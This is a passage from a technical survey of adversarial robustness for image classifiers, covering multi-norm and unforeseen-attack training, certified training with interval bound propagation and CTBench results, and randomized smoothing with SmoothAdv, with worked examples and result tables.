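Zhang and Wang's approach differs most from earlier work. They train one l1 network and one l-infinity network, find a curve of robust networks between the two sets of weights, and take specialists from points along it. In three layers of the final network, a router sends each input to one of four specialists. An attacker could try to steer an image to a specialist that is weak in the relevant norm, so Zhang and Wang exclude points on the curve whose worst-norm accuracy is more than two percentage points below the best. They tested the final network with AutoAttack, but hard switching between specialists can mask gradients, so a high AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness here than for an ordinary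 network.

Other recent work aims to reduce computation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) adapts the choice of attack during training and reports results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods, in several cases with much less computation.

### Changes that no small ball contains

Shifting an image by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, but it can be a very large perturbation in every norm. If a CIFAR-10 image has a vertical edge between black and white, the shift flips 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, from one extreme to the other. The l-infinity norm of that change is 1 and the l2 norm is about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual l2 budget. A small rotation has a similar effect along every sharp edge.

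Norm-based training sometimes makes networks more robust to changes like these and sometimes makes them more vulnerable. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks against eight attacks that were not used to train any of them. The table shows six of the attacks; the other two used snow and a striped noise pattern.

| Attack | Ordinary training | l-infinity | l2 | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
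| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| A few pixels, changed freely | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 39.5% |
| A patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| A frame around the image | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Changes to the JPEG encoding | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 38.7% |
| All eight attacks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |

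The l-infinity network resists warping well, whereas the ordinary network fails almost completely. Under fog, the l-infinity network does worse than the ordinary one. Sparse changes fool it nearly every time, and Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not measure robustness to such changes. Training with E-AT helps a good deal against sparse changes, as expected, because the method includes l1, but an attacker who can choose among all eight attacks would still fool the E-AT network on 84% of images.

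Wu and colleagues digitally simulated two attacks that someone could carry out with a printer. One fills a pair of eyeglass frames, covering 6.5% of a face image, with adversarial colours. The best of their PGD-trained networks had less than 70% accuracy on unaltered faces and less than 40% under strong versions of this attack. The other attack puts adversarial stickers on stop signs. In that test, which used only 40 images, most PGD-trained networks were no better or only slightly better than an undefended one, and the best had less than 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues found that the same networks were much more robust to the norm-bounded attacks used in their training, so the failures come mainly from a mismatch between the training and test attacks.

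They got much better results by switching to a training attack that places a rectangle anywhere in the image and runs PGD on the pixels inside, with a very large budget. The resulting networks were highly robust to the eyeglasses and the stickers, even though neither is a rectangle. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies fine-tuning a robust network as new attacks appear. It covers a wider range of changes, including attacks that distort shapes or shift colours.

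All of these methods need the allowed changes specified in a form that an attack can search. Unrestricted edits, such as repainting the background or replacing the photograph with another of the same object, only have to preserve the true label, and no formula can check that. A norm bound is a rough substitute even for the changes it allows, since some perturbations at 8/255 change what people see in the image.

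## How does certified training use attacks?

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. Training only on an upper bound gives networks that are easy to verify but lose a lot of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The best current methods therefore combine the bound with an attack such as PGD, and nearly all of them compute the bound with interval bound propagation (IBP).

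### Interval bound propagation

IBP calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. For an l-infinity budget, it starts from a box with the image at its centre and a radius of ε in every coordinate. If a box has centre μ and radius r, a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds b turns it into a box with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

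where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer applies ReLU to both limits of each coordinate. The last layer gives a lower limit for the correct class's logit minus each of the others. If all these limits are positive, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. Putting them into the cross-entropy formula gives the IBP loss, which is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Computing it costs about as much as two forward passes, one with W and one with |W|, and gradient descent can minimise it like any other loss.

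The bound is often loose, because separate limits for each unit contain no information about how the units vary together. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and a two-class network has the margin

1 + ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x).

Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the margin is 1 plus the first unit minus 1.5 times the second. The margin then equals 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x). Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 1, the largest allowed input, so the network is robust. IBP bounds each unit separately, giving both a range of 0 to 1. Its lower bound on the margin therefore takes the first unit as 0 and the second as 1, which gives 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. No input produces that combination, but because the bound is negative, IBP cannot certify the network.

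A network that computed 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x) with a single hidden unit would have the same outputs, and its IBP bound would be exactly 0.5. Training on the IBP loss pushes the weights towards arrangements like this, where contributions from different units do not cancel.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this effect with tightness, the width of the true output range divided by the width of the IBP range. In the example, the true range is 0.5 to 1 and the IBP range is −0.5 to 2, so the tightness is 0.2. They proved that for a linear network with random initial weights, tightness shrinks exponentially with the network's depth and in inverse proportion to the square root of its width. With a single hidden layer of 500 units, tightness is about 0.056.

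IBP training raises tightness but lowers accuracy. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255, PGD training gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2% on unaltered images, while IBP training gave a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A theoretical result may explain why accuracy drops so much. IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, this means that only 19 of the 100 signs in the overall weight matrix can be chosen freely.

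### Three ways to mix a bound with an attack

In the two-unit example, a successful attack finds x = 1, where the margin is 0.5 and the two-class loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), is 0.474. Adversarial training would use only this loss. IBP training would use only the loss at the IBP margin of −0.5, which is 0.974.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

With α = 0.2, the training loss is 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.574.

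Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, which computes the IBP bound over a small box inside the ball. An attack first searches for a point with a high loss, which becomes the center of the box. If the box has a radius of 0.2, the attack searches between −0.8 and 0.8 so that the box fits inside the original range. It finds x = 0.8, which gives the box [0.6, 1]. Both hidden units now lie between 0.6 and 1, so IBP's lowest margin is 1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, with a loss of 0.644. Shrinking the box to a point would give PGD training, and expanding it to the whole ball would give IBP training. On the same four-layer network at 2/255, SABR reached a tightness of only 0.182 but certified 57.7% of test images, compared with 51.3% for IBP.

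*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents TAPS, which splits the network into early and later layers. IBP carries the full input box through the early layers, and PGD then searches the resulting box of hidden values for the point that most increases the loss. IBP overestimates the perturbation's effect in the early layers, PGD may underestimate it in the later ones, and the two errors partly cancel.

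How much TAPS gains over IBP depends on where the network is split. If the split comes after the two hidden units in the example, the attack can set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which gives the same impossible margin of −0.5 as IBP. If instead an early layer computes h = ReLU(x) once, a later layer makes the two copies, and the split falls between them, the attack varies only h, between 0 and 1, and finds the true minimum of 0.5.

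To train the early layers under TAPS, Mao and colleagues use an artificial gradient. The weights in these layers affect the loss by moving the edges of the hidden box, but when the attack's point is not on an edge, moving the edge slightly does not change the loss, so the true gradient is zero. The artificial gradient has full strength when the point is on an edge and falls steadily to zero at the centre of the box. They also run a separate attack for each wrong class and multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss. A variant called STAPS replaces the full input box with SABR's small one.

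### The guarantee comes from the verifier

The mixed losses in the example, 0.574 and 0.644, are both above the true worst-case loss of 0.474, but they can also fall below it. If the attack starts at x = −0.5, where ReLU is flat, the gradient is zero, so the attack stays there and finds a margin of 1, with a loss of 0.313. SABR's small box would also have a loss of 0.313, and the MTL-IBP average would be 0.445, both below the true value. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust.

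The proof comes from a verifier run on the finished network. In the example, it could consider negative and positive x separately. If x is negative, both units are 0 and the margin is 1. If x is positive, both units equal x, so the margin is 1 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.5. This proves the network robust even though IBP failed to do so. Complete verifiers do the same for real networks, but with far more cases.

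Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) show in *CTBENCH* how much depends on this last step. They certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three methods: IBP; CROWN-IBP, which tightens IBP with linear bounds on the ReLU units; and MN-BaB, a complete verifier.

| Training method | Certified by IBP | By CROWN-IBP | By MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
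| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy of the three, but the IBP bound in its training loss certifies almost none of that accuracy. Training took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and certification took about 75 hours. Mixed losses became practical only once verifiers could handle the networks trained with them.

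The bound still has to be part of the training loss. In an MNIST experiment at a budget of 0.3, training on the TAPS loss without the IBP factor gave 94.5% accuracy under attack but only 17.5% certified accuracy, and verification took an average of 817 seconds per image. These figures cover only the part of the test set that the verifier processed in two days. With the IBP factor, certified accuracy was 93.62% and the average time was 6.9 seconds. In a separate test on a small network, TAPS estimated the exact worst-case loss more accurately than PGD, SABR or IBP. The training loss therefore has to keep the network simple enough to verify, as well as estimate the worst-case loss accurately.

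### CTBench

Papers on certified training had often copied other methods' scores from earlier publications, although the verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning differed. For CTBench, Mao, Balauca and Vechev reimplemented six certified and two adversarial training methods in one library. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method, tuned each method's settings, and gave the MN-BaB verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for every method except EDAC, an adversarial method.

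| Training method | Unaltered, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
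| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The certified scores for PGD are again estimates from ten images.

At 2/255, adding an attack to the loss clearly helps. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 11 points higher. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of IBP and the four mixed methods are all within 0.3 points of each other. Over three random seeds, IBP averaged 34.99% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18, so the difference is too small to rank them by certified accuracy. The mixed methods are still more accurate than IBP on unaltered images.

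The best settings also differ between the two budgets. MTL-IBP worked best with an IBP weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's small box had a tenth of the training radius at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255. Training apparently has to rely much more on the bound at the larger budget to keep the network verifiable, so the attack contributes less.

The CTBench results only partly support the claim, often made in this field's papers, that tighter bounds make worse training losses because the losses become harder to optimise. CROWN-IBP, which uses the tighter bound, certifies 2.7 points less than IBP at 8/255 but 1.1 points more at 2/255. It also certifies 2.3 points more on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255.

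Mao, Balauca and Vechev also conclude that certified training can beat PGD training even under attack at large budgets, since SABR scores 36.11% at 8/255 and PGD 35.93%. Their PGD baseline is probably too weak to support this. Melis and colleagues compared two PGD-trained networks of the same architecture, one trained for 240 epochs with CTBench's standard settings and the other for 30 epochs with a different optimiser. The first scored 35.93% under AutoAttack and the second 42.55%. Robust overfitting is a likely reason for the difference. Compared with the 30-epoch network, certified training at 8/255 gives accuracy more than six points lower under attack and over 20 points lower on unaltered images.

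The certified networks tend to fail on the same images. At 2/255, none of the six could be certified on 2,350 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, this would happen on only about 35 images. The choice of complete verifier matters little by comparison, since MN-BaB and OVAL, another complete verifier, disagreed on just 15 images.

CTBench covers only the l-infinity norm, whose ball is a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds a network's outputs over a box, so it would have to replace an l2 ball with the smallest box around it. With pixels scaled to [0, 1], the box around an l2 ball of radius 1 covers every pixel's whole range, and the resulting bound would be useless. l2 certificates for large networks usually come from randomized smoothing and are probabilistic.

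### Batch normalisation and tuning

Part of CTBench's improvement over earlier results came from fixing the training code. CTBench found two common mistakes in how certified training handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer using their mean and variance over a batch of images.

One mistake with batch normalization arises when a batch is too large for the computer's memory, so the program processes it in smaller pieces and adds up the gradients. Some programs also computed the mean and variance separately for each piece, which made these statistics noisier and lost much of the benefit of a large batch. The other mistake was to use different statistics for different parts of the loss. The loss on unaltered images used statistics from the current batch, while the attack used running averages from earlier batches, so the two parts were effectively computed with slightly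 different networks.

CTBench computes the batch normalization statistics once, from the whole batch of unaltered images, and uses them for the attack, the bounds and the ordinary loss. A trainer can then safely add some loss on unaltered images to the robust loss, which improved both ordinary and certified accuracy at small perturbation budgets.

Tuning also improved certified accuracy. Networks trained with previously published settings often overfitted, so Mao, Balauca and Vechev added a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values and adjusted its strength until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. For IBP on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.18% with the same settings in the new library, and to 93.80% after tuning. Nearly all of this gain came from tuning, but the effects of tuning and of the corrected code are generally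 hard to separate because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

Better baselines make the progress since IBP look smaller. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points in the published results to 0.15 in CTBench. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it fell from 10.4 points to 8.4, which is still a large improvement. All the certified accuracies may be slightly too high, because they come from the same validation images used for tuning.

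### AD-CERT: learning from a robust teacher

AD-CERT, the 2026 method by Melis and colleagues, keeps the IBP loss but changes what the network learns from the attack. It uses a second network, the teacher, which has already gone through adversarial training and does not change. The loss is

(1 − α) · KL( teacher's p(x), network's p(x + δ) ) + α · IBP loss,

where KL is the divergence that TRADES also uses. PGD computes δ against the network in training, which then learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

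Cross-entropy with the true label always falls as the margin grows, so minimizing it always favors a larger margin. A teacher gives the margin a finite target. If the teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the only other class 0.1, the KL term is lowest when the margin on the attacked image is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

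Using the CTBench library and architecture, they obtained the following results. The MTL-IBP figures are CTBench's own.

| Dataset and budget | AD-CERT, unaltered | AD-CERT, certified | MTL-IBP, unaltered | MTL-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

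These are the highest certified accuracies for ordinary ReLU networks in the comparison, but the margins are small. SortNet, a special architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value, reaches 40.39% at 8/255. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%.

Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities, by 5.40 points. This comparison uses their own run of CC-DIST at 2/255, which used AD-CERT's settings and certified 59.80%. The published result for CC-DIST is 64.60%, about half a point below AD-CERT, so most of the 5.40 points probably comes from differences in training and tuning. CC-DIST also has higher ordinary accuracy, at 81.55%.

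The attack is essential for passing on the teacher's robustness. In tests at 8/255 without the IBP term, a network that copied the teacher only on unaltered images scored 0.52% under AutoAttack, while one that matched the teacher's answers on attacked images scored 41.64%. In the full method, the teacher's robustness made little difference. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy only from 35.85% to 35.37%, so much of the benefit may come from softer targets.

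### Why a weak attack is enough

Certified training can use much weaker attacks than adversarial training. In CTBench, MTL-IBP did best with a single attack step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and more steps lowered certified accuracy. For TAPS on MNIST at 0.3, increasing the number of attack steps from 1 to 100 raised certified accuracy only from 93.36% to 93.46%.

The bound probably helps the attack by making the loss smoother. A ReLU unit that switches on or off inside the ball puts a kink in the loss, so the gradient at one point is a less reliable guide to the loss elsewhere in the ball. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev sampled points around MNIST images, they found about a third as many switching units in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with EDAC at the same budget of 0.1.

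A smoother loss should also protect single-step training against catastrophic overfitting. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tests whether certified losses can prevent this overfitting when the goal is accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy.

### Certified losses against catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often uses deep networks, on which the IBP loss can be very large. De Palma and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the loss was more than 10¹⁰ times larger on their 18-layer residual network than on their smaller convolutional networks. They therefore tested two alternatives to MTL-IBP.

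Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

(attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α.

With the earlier losses of 0.474 and 0.974 and α = 0.2, Exp-IBP gives 0.548, close to MTL-IBP's 0.574. If the IBP loss were a million, MTL-IBP would give about 200,000 and Exp-IBP about 8.7. Exp-IBP can therefore put substantial weight on the bound without the bound dominating the attack loss.

ForwAbs adds a penalty that takes only one forward pass, which is less computation than the IBP loss needs. It passes the width of the input box through the absolute values of the weights and ignores the ReLU units. In the two-unit example, the input width of 2 becomes 1 × 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5, compared with an IBP output width of 2.5 and a true width of 0.5. The penalty is even looser than IBP, but lowering it also lowers the IBP loss.

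On CIFAR-10, all three methods prevented the collapse of plain FGSM training at 8/255 and 24/255. They also prevented the collapse of N-FGSM, the single-step method with extra noise, at 20/255 and 24/255. At 24/255, residual networks trained with these methods were more robust to AutoAttack than those trained with five-step PGD, and took less time to train. However, De Palma and colleagues had tuned the methods for 24/255, and with the same settings the methods did much worse than N-FGSM at 12/255.

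The certified losses worked better with smaller networks and longer training. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs for a seven-layer convolutional network trained for 160 epochs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
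| IBP, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

ForwAbs prevents N-FGSM from collapsing at the two larger CIFAR-10 budgets and makes almost no difference at 8/255, where N-FGSM does not collapse anyway. Pure IBP training cannot suffer catastrophic overfitting because it uses no attack. At 24/255, pure IBP training has the highest accuracy, and IBP certifies 16.56% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

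That result is less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing would score 10%, and a budget of 24/255 is three times the standard 8/255, at which some perturbations already change what people see. The long schedule may also have hurt PGD training through robust overfitting. At 8/255, pure IBP is almost 11 points behind ten-step PGD.

The remedy also transfers poorly to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, none of the certified losses beat multi-step PGD training, and ELLE, a single-step method that penalises non-linearity directly, did better at every budget. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed on the residual network, but adding the MTL-IBP loss made it collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive MTL-IBP is to its weight α on deep networks, and left the loss out of their later experiments.

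## How are l2 attacks used with randomized smoothing?

Randomized smoothing is the usual source of l2 certificates for large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It only needs the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) worked out the method's exact guarantee, when no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

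### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier, called the base network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often for

x + η,

where each coordinate of the noise η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f gives the top class to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose l2 norm is below

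R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues asked which base network with the same p would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move, its share of votes for the original class is

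Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share from 0.9 to as little as 0.61, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, where the vote can flip. The worst case depends only on the length of δ, so the certified region is an l2 ball. Because f might be that linear classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from σ and p alone.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 norm of about 28, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. Raising σ enlarges R for a given p, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

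The formula certifies nothing when p is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a version using the runner-up's share q can still certify a positive radius in that case. The radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), or about 0.18 for σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2.

### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

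1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class may be the most common in a small sample partly by luck. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the lower limit is about 0.90 and the certified radius is again 0.64.

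Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic certificates, calls this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses and says that lowering it takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated, because in the example, cutting the permitted error a thousandfold, to one in a million, lowers the radius only from 0.641 to about 0.637 with the same 100,000 samples.

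The number of samples limits the largest radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A network with σ = 0.25 therefore has a certified accuracy of zero at any radius above 0.95.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Prediction without a radius can use 100 samples and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. An attacker can exploit the sampling to some extent, even inside the certified radius, by making the vote so close that the program abstains.

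### How SmoothAdv attacks the vote

The proof assumes nothing about the base network f, so the certificate is equally valid whether f was trained against a strong attack, a weak one or none. A weak training attack can leave p low and the radii small, but it cannot make the smoothed network look more robust than it is, as it can in ordinary adversarial training. A better attack may enlarge the radii.

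Some special training is still necessary, because an ordinary network has never seen images this noisy and often misclassifies them. Cohen and colleagues trained on images with Gaussian noise and no attack. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added an attack on the smoothed classifier, which they called SmoothAdv. For an image x with label y, it works as follows:

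1. Draw m noise samples η₁, …, η_m, and start from x′ = x.
2. Average the probability that the base network gives the correct class over the m noisy copies of x′, and take the gradient of

   −log( (1/m) Σ F(x′ + ηᵢ)_y ),

   where F(·)_y is that probability.
3. Use the gradient for one l2 step of PGD or DDN, the attack that adjusts direction and length separately. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps, keeping the same noise throughout.
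4. Train the base network on the m noisy copies of the final x′, with label y.

An attack on the base network f alone searches for a single point that f misclassifies. If that point lies in a small misclassified region, f still classifies most of the noisy copies around it correctly, so the vote does not change. To fool the smoothed classifier g, an attack has to move the input to a point where f misclassifies most of the noisy copies.

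Averaging the losses of the noisy copies, instead of their probabilities, also gives the wrong target. Suppose there are two classes and four noisy copies, and an attack can reach either of two points:

| | Correct-class probabilities | Average of the losses | Loss of the average | Votes for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 2.38 | 0.39 | 3 of 4 |
| Point B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 4 |

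An attack that maximises the average loss selects A, where one copy is extremely wrong but the vote is still right, whereas SmoothAdv selects B, where the vote is wrong. Salman and colleagues report that Cohen's group had tried maximising the average loss and found it ineffective as an attack.

With m = 1 the two losses are identical, and Salman and colleagues used m = 1 for all their ImageNet training. SmoothAdv's advantage there must come from including the noise in the attack, not from the order of averaging. On CIFAR-10, they also compared SmoothAdv, with m = 1 and two steps, to training on adversarial examples found by running PGD on the base network without noise. SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy, even when noise was added to the PGD examples before training.

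One noise sample is too few for testing a trained smoothed classifier. With one sample (m = 1), SmoothAdv was weaker than plain PGD on the base network, but it grew stronger with more samples, up to about 128. Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient from forward passes alone, but that attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

### Cost, and the choice between PGD and DDN

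Training with T attack steps and m noisy copies of each image takes m(T + 1) forward-backward passes per image, because each attack step and the weight update take m passes. Training on one noisy copy without an attack takes one pass. Two steps with m = 1 take three passes, and ten steps with m = 8 take 88, the most of any setting Salman and colleagues tried. On ImageNet they used only one PGD step or two DDN steps, and training on four GPUs took up to six days, compared with about two for noise alone.

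Rony and colleagues had already used DDN in ordinary adversarial training, where it supplies examples close to the decision boundary. In SmoothAdv with m = 1, DDN did better than PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10, but PGD did better on ImageNet, where its best network certified 27% of images at radius 2.0, compared with 23% for DDN. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with m = 1, σ = 0.5 and, for the attacks, a training budget of 1.

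| Training attack | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, noise only | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 63% | 44% | 25% | 14% |
| PGD, 6 steps | 62% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| DDN, 2 steps | 57% | 46% | 33% | 23% |
| DDN, 6 steps | 55% | 45% | 35% | 24% |

DDN does not seem to act simply like PGD with a larger budget, although it lowers accuracy at radius 0 more than PGD does, as a larger budget would. Doubling the budget of two-step PGD raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only to 28%. Two steps of DDN also beat six steps of PGD, with less than half the computation.

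### Certified accuracy in 2019

The next table shows certified accuracy with and without SmoothAdv, using the best noise level for each radius. The CIFAR-10 figures are from Salman and colleagues. The ImageNet figures are from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the main training methods.

| l2 radius | CIFAR-10, noise only | CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | ImageNet, noise only | ImageNet, SmoothAdv |
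|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19.4% | 26.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the SmoothAdv networks' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy under attack of networks trained only with noise. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the SmoothAdv networks were more robust, not just easier to certify.

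The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is less certain. Salman and colleagues chose the best network for each radius from a large grid of settings, while the baseline was chosen from only a few noise levels. Sun and colleagues trained a stronger baseline with four noisy copies of each image, which reached 50.0% at radius 0.5, about halfway from the original baseline to SmoothAdv's 58%.

An l2 certificate also implies an l-infinity one, since the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.435. Salman and colleagues used this to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, more than the 65.08% that AD-CERT reached in 2026. However, their certificates are probabilistic, and the networks they selected from included some trained on extra data. The conversion also falls behind deterministic methods at larger budgets. At 8/255 it needs an l2 radius of 1.74, where SmoothAdv certifies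 about 24%, compared with roughly 35% for the deterministic methods.

### Who gains from the attack

Several later methods enlarge the certified radii without perturbing the image adversarially. MACER directly maximises an estimate of the certified radius, and Consistency penalises a network whose predictions differ between noisy copies of an image. CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently and attacks the noise within a small neighbourhood. Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, and the table shows their results for σ = 0.5.

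| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

MACER matches SmoothAdv without using an attack, so attacks are not the only way to get larger radii. Every method does worse at radius 0 than training with noise alone. Sun and colleagues found that these methods raise p on images the network already classifies well and lower it on hard ones.

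They blame the field's habit of ranking methods by average certified radius. Because Φ⁻¹(p) rises steeply near p = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

To demonstrate the problem, Sun and colleagues designed a method that deliberately neglects hard images. It drops images with a low p partway through training and shows the network those with large radii more often. It also runs PGD on the noise to find noise of the same length that makes the base network err. This method had the highest average radius of any they tested on CIFAR-10. Its gains at large radii are real, but a user who cares about hard images would be better off training with noise alone. They recommend comparing certified accuracy at each radius instead of the average radius.

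### Newer training methods

The strongest competition to SmoothAdv now comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses such a model to denoise images before passing them to an off-the-shelf classifier. The classifier needs no special training because it receives nearly clean images. The certificate still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as f.

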